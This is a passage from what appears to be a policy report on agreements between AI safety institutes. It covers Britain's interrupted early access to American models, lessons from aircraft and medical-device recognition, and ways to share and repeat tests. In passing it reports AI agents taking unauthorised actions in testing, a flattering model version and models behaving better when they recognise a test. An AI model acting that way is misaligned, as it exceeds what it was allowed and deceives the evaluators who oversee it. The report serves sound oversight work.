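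The reversal also became public through a newspaper, when the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that his government had worked with the Americans to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" was careful, because ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying.

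The 17 days often given for the interruption is the time between two newspaper reports, and the request itself may have lasted longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between the release and the reversal. Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example is weak evidence that those two had resumed. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but his earlier remark about permanence shows that he didn't treat the matter as settled.

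### Why the memorandum gave Britain no claim

The published summary of the 2024 memorandum uses the verb "intend", as British officials do when they don't want to create legal obligations. Under Foreign Office guidance, they should avoid words such as "shall" and "agree" in a memorandum of understanding and keep them for treaties. The summary contains nothing that Britain could have enforced in court or through arbitration.

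The two institutes also planned to "share model access", as the AI Security Institute put it, but the American institute could share only the access that developers chose to give it. The developers were not parties to the memorandum. When the White House asked them to hold back their models, they could comply, and neither they nor the US government would be breaking a binding promise to Britain. Stronger verbs alone would not have changed this. Britain would have needed a promise that the US government would not stop developers from giving the British institute access, or would do so only for stated reasons and a limited time.

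British law also gave AISI no power to demand models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could do so. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant this power, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

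A British law would have had limited reach, however. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. If an American export order forbade Anthropic to show the model to foreigners, the company would have to obey it and stay out of the British market. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other and stop depending on commercial contracts. That approach is more promising because the US government imposed the June block and reportedly made the September request.

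### The threat to Canadian aircraft

The United States and Canada have accepted much of each other's aircraft certification work for decades, under an agreement far more detailed than the AI memorandum. On 29 January 2026, President Trump announced on social media that the United States was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada. He said this would last until Canada certified several jets from the American company Gulfstream. He also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft.

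Some of the Gulfstream models had been flying with American approval for years, but Canada's agreement with the United States still allowed it to examine the designs itself, so a slow review was not necessarily a breach. Canada may also have had a technical reason for the delay. The FAA had given Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to show that its two newest models fully met a rule about ice in the fuel system. Canada's regulator had been caught unprepared by the 737 MAX's problems, so it might well have wanted to see that evidence before approving the two models.

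Trump's announcement did not cancel any certificates. Under American law, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate if safety and the public interest require it, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. A trade dispute is not a safety reason. The FAA could in principle have found a safety reason, but it would have had to explain why aircraft it considered safe on 28 January had become unsafe by the next day, and defend that explanation on appeal.

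Carrying out the threat would also have hurt Americans. The data company Cirium counted more than 5,000 Canadian-made aircraft on the American register, including many of the regional jets that connect smaller cities to large airlines' hubs. A White House official soon said that the president hadn't meant aircraft already in operation. The FAA did not ground them, and Canada reportedly approved some of the Gulfstream models within weeks. The threat may have sped up Canada's review, or the review may have been nearly finished anyway. If the threat did speed it up, the agreement survived, but the review that protects passengers became somewhat less independent.

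### How Switzerland lost recognition of its medical devices

Switzerland and the EU have had a treaty on mutual recognition since 2002. It covers 20 groups of products. For example, it let Swiss manufacturers sell hip implants across the EU with a certificate from a Swiss testing body. In return, Switzerland accepted devices with EU certificates.

Recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland lapsed on 26 May 2021, although neither side had cancelled the treaty that provided for it. Stricter EU rules for devices took effect that day, and the treaty's chapter on devices needed an update to match them. The EU would not agree to the update without progress on a broader treaty about how Switzerland would follow EU law and settle disputes. The two sides had been negotiating the broader treaty for seven years, and their disagreements over it, such as how to protect Swiss wages,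 were unrelated to the quality of medical devices. The Swiss government ended those negotiations the same day.

Swiss manufacturers then had to follow the same procedures as manufacturers in any other non-EU country. They needed a representative inside the EU, new labels, and certificates from an EU-recognised body. The EU stopped accepting even certificates the Swiss body had issued before the lapse. The industry association, Swiss Medtech, which was lobbying for a solution, estimated the initial cost at 114 million francs, followed by 75 million a year. The Swiss regulator lost its place in the EU's joint monitoring of devices, so it could no longer rely on getting the same warnings about faulty devices.

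Switzerland responded in three ways:

- It continued to accept EU certificates without getting anything in return, because its hospitals needed the products.
- It required foreign manufacturers to appoint a representative in Switzerland, with deadlines that ran to July 2022, and began building its own database of devices.
- In November 2022, its parliament told the government to prepare to accept devices approved outside Europe, such as those approved by the American FDA.

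The first measure kept most supplies coming. The second gave Swiss authorities someone to hold responsible, but also gave small foreign manufacturers a reason to stop selling in a small market. The third would make Switzerland less dependent on the EU, though it takes years to put into practice.

In December 2024 Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a package of agreements that would restore recognition, but it still needed Swiss approval. The treaty's chapter on drug factory inspections continued to operate throughout, so inspectors on each side could keep relying on the other's inspections while the dispute blocked recognition for pacemakers.

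### Whether a treaty would have been safer

| | British access to American AI models | Canadian aircraft | Swiss medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Non-binding memorandum, voluntary agreements with developers | Bilateral agreement, backed by each country's aviation law | Binding treaty |
| Cause of the dispute | US wish to review models first | Slow approval of American jets | Talks on a wider treaty |
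| What happened | At least one model withheld | No certificates withdrawn | Recognition ended |
| Duration | 17 days between press reports | A threat only | More than five years |

The treaty held up worst of the three, but the dispute over Switzerland's relationship with the EU was also much larger than the other two, so this doesn't show that treaties are useless. The treaty obliged each side to accept certificates under the existing rules, but it did not ensure that both would agree to an update when the rules changed. Medical device rules change about once a decade, while AI institutes revise their tests every few months. If an AI treaty named particular tests, either government could let it lapse by refusing to update the list.

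In the Canadian case, US domestic law probably mattered more than the international agreement. The law allowed the FAA to withdraw certificates only on certain grounds and gave the manufacturer a right of appeal. British testers of American models have no equivalent protection. A company might be able to challenge the loss of an export licence, but it could not challenge a request from the White House in the same way, and the British institute is not a party in either case.

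A treaty could still help by requiring a government to give notice and reasons. In September, British officials could not cite a promised deadline for the US review. A 30-day deadline, for example, would have let the US go first while limiting Britain's wait.

### Whether dependence on each other would have been safer

Canada had some protection because Americans needed its aircraft. Switzerland and the EU also needed each other's devices, but the EU's market is so much larger that a break cost Swiss companies far more than it cost their European competitors.

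Britain's position on AI is more like Switzerland's, because it depends on American developers for the models and the Americans depend on Britain for less. But Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The American institute has also used AISI's Inspect software, which is open source, so Britain couldn't withdraw it.

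Good testing may not win much goodwill. In August the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, which is useful to know but embarrassing for the companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride said any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The reversal a month later suggests he may have been too pessimistic, but it followed private lobbying, and another minister might not have succeeded.

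Britain could make itself harder to exclude by offering things the US government wants and can't easily get elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI focus more on researching verification and ways to identify and trace AI agents. This work would be valuable to American officials and would depend less on seeing each new model first. But it would take time, and the institute would have to avoid spreading its technical staff too thinly.

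### Whether a larger group would have been safer

Britain already belonged to the network of AI institutes with the United States, and coordinates it, but this gave Britain no claim to American models because members don't owe each other access. Canada was in a slightly better position because it and the United States both belong to ICAO. Under the Chicago Convention, Canadian-registered jets could probably have kept flying to the United States on their Canadian certificates, whatever Trump did about the American register. The convention would not have protected Bombardier jets on the American register.

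A multilateral body can lose an important member too. The United States, the World Health Organization's largest funder, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and did so a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and reduced its staff. Other countries still had a common system for reporting outbreaks, and the year's notice gave the organisation some time to plan. If those countries had only had separate health agreements with the United States, its departure would have left them with no agreement among themselves.

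The network of AI institutes would also survive an American departure, but it would lose early access to American closed models, which the nine remaining members couldn't replace. They could make up for the lost money and go on comparing methods and testing open-weight models. Britain had planned closer work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada months before the September request, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These partners can share staff, tests and warnings with Britain, but they would all depend on the same few American companies for early access.

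## Which mechanisms could an AI evaluation agreement use?

Governments signed more agreements on AI testing in 2026. Britain and Australia promised joint research and staff exchanges (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). The Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange methods, tools and evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). The published descriptions of these agreements, and of the one between Britain and Canada, include no commitment to use each other's results.

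### What a government could accept

The Future Society, a non-profit research group, suggests in *Safer together* that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility across the network of institutes, which would save money and spare developers repeated tests. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) recommends agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared minimum standard.

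For the most advanced models, there is no certificate to recognise yet. The EU's AI Act lets testing bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU certify some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, but general-purpose models don't go through that procedure. An institute could accept a measurement today, for example that a model solved 42 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but its government would still have to decide whether that result is alarming. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about AI in machines such as robots, similarly favours compatible test methods and safety warnings across borders without "automatic recognition of another jurisdiction's approval".

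Even an agreement to accept another party's measurements needs more than a promise. The table lists nine mechanisms from nuclear, aviation and medicines regulation and what each would need. Some of what they need already exists in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

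| Mechanism | What made it work elsewhere | Does AI testing meet that condition? | What institutes would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Written criteria, and assessors who watched inspectors at work | Partly: the EU code has criteria for evaluators | A fuller list of criteria, and permission to watch real tests |
| Confidence-building period | A method agreed beforehand, and a separate start date for each partner | Partly: the network has run joint exercises | A year of separate tests on the same open-weight models |
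| Joint review | The same product at the same time, with the company's consent | Yes, when the developer agrees | Consent that covers named partners in advance |
| Recognition by test domain | A procedure that other laboratories can repeat | Only for simple automated tests | Common methods for agents and safeguards |
| Notice of product changes | A duty to report changes, and a line between minor and major ones | Mostly not | Version records, and a rule for when to retest |
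| Incident alerts | Agreed categories and deadlines | Only within the EU code | Shared definitions, and staff on call |
| Safeguard clause | A partner that could examine the product itself | Not for closed models | A right of access alongside the right to refuse |
| Audits of institutes | Outside auditors who followed up on problems | No | A shared team of auditors, and expiry dates for results |
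| Terms for later members | Published conditions that an outsider could meet | No | Entry tests, and a period as an observer |

### Checking the testers

An assessment of an institute could start from the code's three requirements for outside evaluators: expertise in the risk together with experience of testing models, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The code accepts evidence of expertise such as a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. Assessors would also have to read the institute's transcripts and watch it find and fix a fault.

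Laboratory accreditation could help later. Accreditation bodies that sign an international recognition arrangement, such as the one run by the laboratory accreditation association ILAC, accept one another's accreditations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' AI governance, counts whether a country's accreditation body has signed one. But a country can meet this criterion because its accreditation body is competent in an unrelated field, such as assessing cement laboratories. These arrangements won't do much for AI until accreditation bodies employ people who understand elicitation, the methods used to bring out a model's full capabilities.

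Institutes also differ greatly in experience. By March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the EU AI Office had evaluated none, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

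A confidence-building period would give a newer institute time to catch up. The partners would first agree on a method and on how much their results may differ, which the FDA had not done when its transition began in 1998. They would then test the same open-weight models separately for a year. Each institute would start using another's results once the two institutes' results had agreed often enough.

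### Starting with the easiest tests

Recognition could begin with the tests covered by the network's guidance. These are automated tests of what a model can do, such as multiple-choice questions and questions with longer answers that software grades. The guidance doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave or tests that need a human expert.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also refers evaluators to the EU code, which requires test results to be accurate for the test itself, informative about use outside the test, and reproducible by another team. Institutes that follow the network's guidance and developers that follow the code therefore already have some common ground.

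Limiting recognition in this way would be fairly safe but not very useful. A score on multiple-choice biology questions is weaker evidence of how dangerous a model is than a study of whether it helps a novice in the laboratory. The simple tests are probably most useful for screening. If a partner's quick tests suggest that a new model is no more capable than last year's, an institute can spend its time on a different model.

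### Whether outside tests count under the EU code

A developer that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk. This is not required if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

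The code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. This definition doesn't exclude a foreign government's institute. Arguably, neither an institute nor a private evaluator is entirely free if it needs the developer's permission for its next test.

A single British test could therefore inform the British government and help the developer meet its commitments in Europe. This may be the quickest way to avoid some duplication, because it requires no treaty, only that the developer choose the British institute and the institute agree. But the result wouldn't bind the AI Office, which could still test the model itself. Under the code, developers needn't repeat parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate, but this doesn't commit the Commission to accepting another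 government's findings.

### Testing a model without holding its weights

An institute can test a model on the developer's servers by sending it questions, without having a copy of the weights. Under the code, developers should give evaluators adequate access for the test. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and some of its internal signals. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

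Remote access could let the developer read the institute's private questions and train the next model on them. The code therefore bars developers from storing or analysing what evaluators send and receive unless the evaluators expressly permit it. An institute has to either trust the developer to obey or use a technical safeguard.

One such safeguard is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it, and gives users a signed record of the software that is running. The code already lists this as a way to protect unreleased weights, and the same hardware could hide an institute's questions from the developer. Allies could probably agree on whose chips to trust.

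In a group of three institutes, each should connect to the developer's server separately. The lead institute then has no special access to pass on, and the developer can cut off one institute after a leak without cutting off the others.

### Who may see the results

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes asking, before sharing anything with the network, whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone misuse a model or build a more capable one. She uses the answers to sort information roughly as follows.

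| Share with the whole network | Decide case by case | Trusted partners at most |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Test results, after the model's release | Test results, before the model's release |
| Test software | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of incidents | Forecasts of what models will be able to do | Weights and other trade secrets |
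| Lessons from running an institute | Early research | Reports of cyber incidents at developers |

An agreement to divide up pre-release testing depends on information in the last column, so a few partners could make one much sooner than the whole network. In their 2024 *Mission Statement*, the network's members planned only to share domestic results "as appropriate". Partners could replace that phrase with a list like Thurnherr's and say who decides doubtful cases.

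The law also limits sharing. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Britain's institute isn't a regulator, so an arrangement with Britain might have to cover the institute explicitly. The institutes' contracts with developers can limit sharing too. The simplest solution is for the developer to name the partners that may see the results when it first grants access, so that the institute doesn't have to ask for permission in the week before a release.

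Classified tests need stricter terms. Allies normally agree not to pass on each other's secret information without the originator's consent. Canada couldn't forward a secret British finding to Australia unless Britain agreed, so the three should settle in advance which findings all of them will receive. An institute could also share a score while keeping the questions secret, and let a partner's security-cleared staff read a sample of them on the institute's premises. The partner should give a score less weight if none of its staff have seen any of the questions.

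### Model updates

A developer may change a model several times a year, and an institute can't repeat every test each time. The EU code has a rule that partners could borrow. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

- It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm.
- The new model scores no higher on short, up-to-date tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't add materially to the risk.
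- No known difference between the models, for example in design or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

In an agreement between institutes, a developer would notify the lead institute of each update, and the lead would decide whether the old results still applied. But the rule mostly catches models that have become more capable. It might well have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, since that version was no better at hacking or biology. Partners would therefore want to add a few tests of behaviour and let any partner request a full retest.

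### Incident alerts

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

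The reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities in the EU. An agreement could require each partner to forward a short warning within a day and send the details later. Partners might also want a deadline shorter than five days for reporting the theft of a model that is good at hacking.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that supports rapid alerts and a common classification of incidents. Four of the governments (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) belong to the network of AI institutes, and the companies include OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

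The declaration's signatories promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with alerts between governments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

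### The right to refuse a result

A safeguard clause, which lets an institute refuse a partner's result, is easy to write for AI because no institute currently has to accept another's results. It is harder to use, because an institute that doubts a partner's test of a closed model needs the developer's permission to run another, whereas a regulator that doubts a foreign inspection can send its own inspector to the factory. The right to refuse a result should therefore come with a right to retest. The developer could grant this at the start by agreeing to give a second institute access within, for example, ten days of a request.

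The partners should also decide what happens before the retest is finished. If Canada rejects a British finding of no serious danger, it could warn its own government and the other partners at once, and publish its reasons after the retest.

### Letting others in

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed tiers of membership, with countries that have established institutes at the core. Tiers would let a government see methods and public results before it can test models itself. They could also become permanent, so the founders should publish what a country must do to move up. Reasonable conditions would be a security inspection, a year of matching results on open-weight models, and one joint test as an observer.

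A larger group also needs someone to run it. The Future Society compared three options. A secretariat that rotates between members spreads influence but loses experience each time it moves. A permanent secretariat in one country keeps its experience but may favour the host. One inside the UN or the OECD would reach more countries but would probably work more slowly with developers. For three institutes, a rotating chair and a shared set of files should be enough.

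China would need separate terms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and written protocols than on evaluations. That suggests offering China the incident definitions and reporting format first.

### Three institutes and 72 tests

Suppose Britain, Canada and Australia each test the same six models a year in four domains: biology and chemistry, hacking, loss of control, and fraud. Together they run 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 tests, but there are only 24 combinations of model and domain. If one institute led each test and a second repeated a quarter of them, they would run 24 + 6 = 30 tests, or 58 per cent fewer. Each model would undergo five tests on average, down from 12. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will object to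 repeated rounds that produce the same evidence, so reducing repeat tests could help persuade them to grant access.

The real saving would be smaller, because an institute has to read a report to rely on it properly. If reading a report takes a quarter as much work as running a test, and the two other institutes both read each of the 24 reports, the reading adds the equivalent of 12 tests and the saving falls to 42 per cent.

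The institutes would also catch fewer of each other's mistakes. Suppose that each institute misses a serious danger one time in ten and, for simplicity, that each of the 24 combinations contains one such danger. The table shows how many of these dangers no tester would catch. The last column assumes that half of each institute's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

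| Arrangement | Tests | Missed, if errors are independent | Missed, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three test everything | 72 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| Two test everything | 48 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| One leads, a quarter repeated | 30 | 1.86 | 2.12 |
| One leads, nothing repeated | 24 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

A second tester provides most of the benefit, and a third adds little, especially if the testers make the same errors. Repeating only a quarter of the tests loses a lot of protection whether or not they do. Thurnherr warns that avoiding duplication altogether could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute depends on the same methods. The second institute should therefore write its own prompts and use at least some of its own tasks, or it will repeat the lead institute's mistakes.

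### How much to repeat

The share of repeated tests should depend on what a mistake would cost. A repeat is worth its cost if

*p* × *m* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the model has a serious danger, *m* the chance that the lead misses it, *d* the chance that the second institute then finds it, *H* the harm that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the repeat. Take *m* = 0.1, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 1.

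- For biology, let *p* = 0.05 and *H* = 1,000. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 4.5, so the repeat is worth it. A third test would bring only 0.45, because the second has usually found the problem already.
- For fraud, let *p* = 0.2 and *H* = 20. The expected benefit is 0.36, so the repeat costs more than it is worth.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but a government would have to be very sure that a biological danger was unlikely or minor before it skipped the second test. The three institutes might settle on something like this:

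| Domain | Repeats out of six | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 6 | 12 |
| Hacking | 3, for the most capable models | 9 |
| Loss of control | 3, for the most capable models | 9 |
| Fraud | 1, chosen at random | 7 |
| **All** | **13** | **37** |

They would still run 49 per cent fewer tests than before. In the calculation, the random repeat to check for fraud takes more work than it saves, but it gives the lead a reason to be careful with all six.

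Institutes are also least willing to share their methods in biology. This is less of a problem when one institute repeats another's test than when it relies on the other's result, because in a repeat each can use its own secret questions and they can compare only their conclusions. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues also recommend keeping tests separate when they need highly sensitive information. Most of the saving would therefore come from the less dangerous domains.

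### Keeping the ability to test alone

If a quarter of the tests were repeated, each institute would run about ten a year instead of 24. How the institutes divide the tests matters as much as how many each one runs. If Britain always led on biology, the Canadian and Australian institutes would gradually lose their biologists, or never hire any. The Future Society favours some specialisation but warns that relying too much on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if a political dispute ended the cooperation.

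The institutes could instead divide the work by model, so that each leads on two of the six models in all four domains. Each would still lead eight tests, but would keep practising in every domain. If one institute left, the other two would have to run 15 tests each, a large increase but a possible one, because their teams would still know how to test in every domain. However, all three institutes would have to maintain tests in every domain. They could reduce this work by letting the strongest team in each domain design the shared part of the test and train the others to run it.

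### What two institutes can do alone

Britain and Canada could adopt several of these terms now without anyone else's agreement. They could assess each other, test open-weight models in parallel, list what they will share, forward warnings within a day, and write down the conditions for a third member to join. They would need developers' consent to divide up tests of unreleased models and to give each other a right to retest.

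Other terms work better with more members. When two institutes get different results, the difference alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. A third result often shows where to look for the error. Two partners that audit each other also have a reason to be lenient, because each will soon be audited by the other. With three members, Australia could audit Canada, Canada could audit Britain, and Britain could audit Australia, so no country would audit its own auditor.

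A common format for results and shared definitions of incidents need the most members, because a developer gains little if two countries use one form and eight others use their own. The network or the Paris signatories would be better placed to write these than any two countries, though two countries could draft and test them first.
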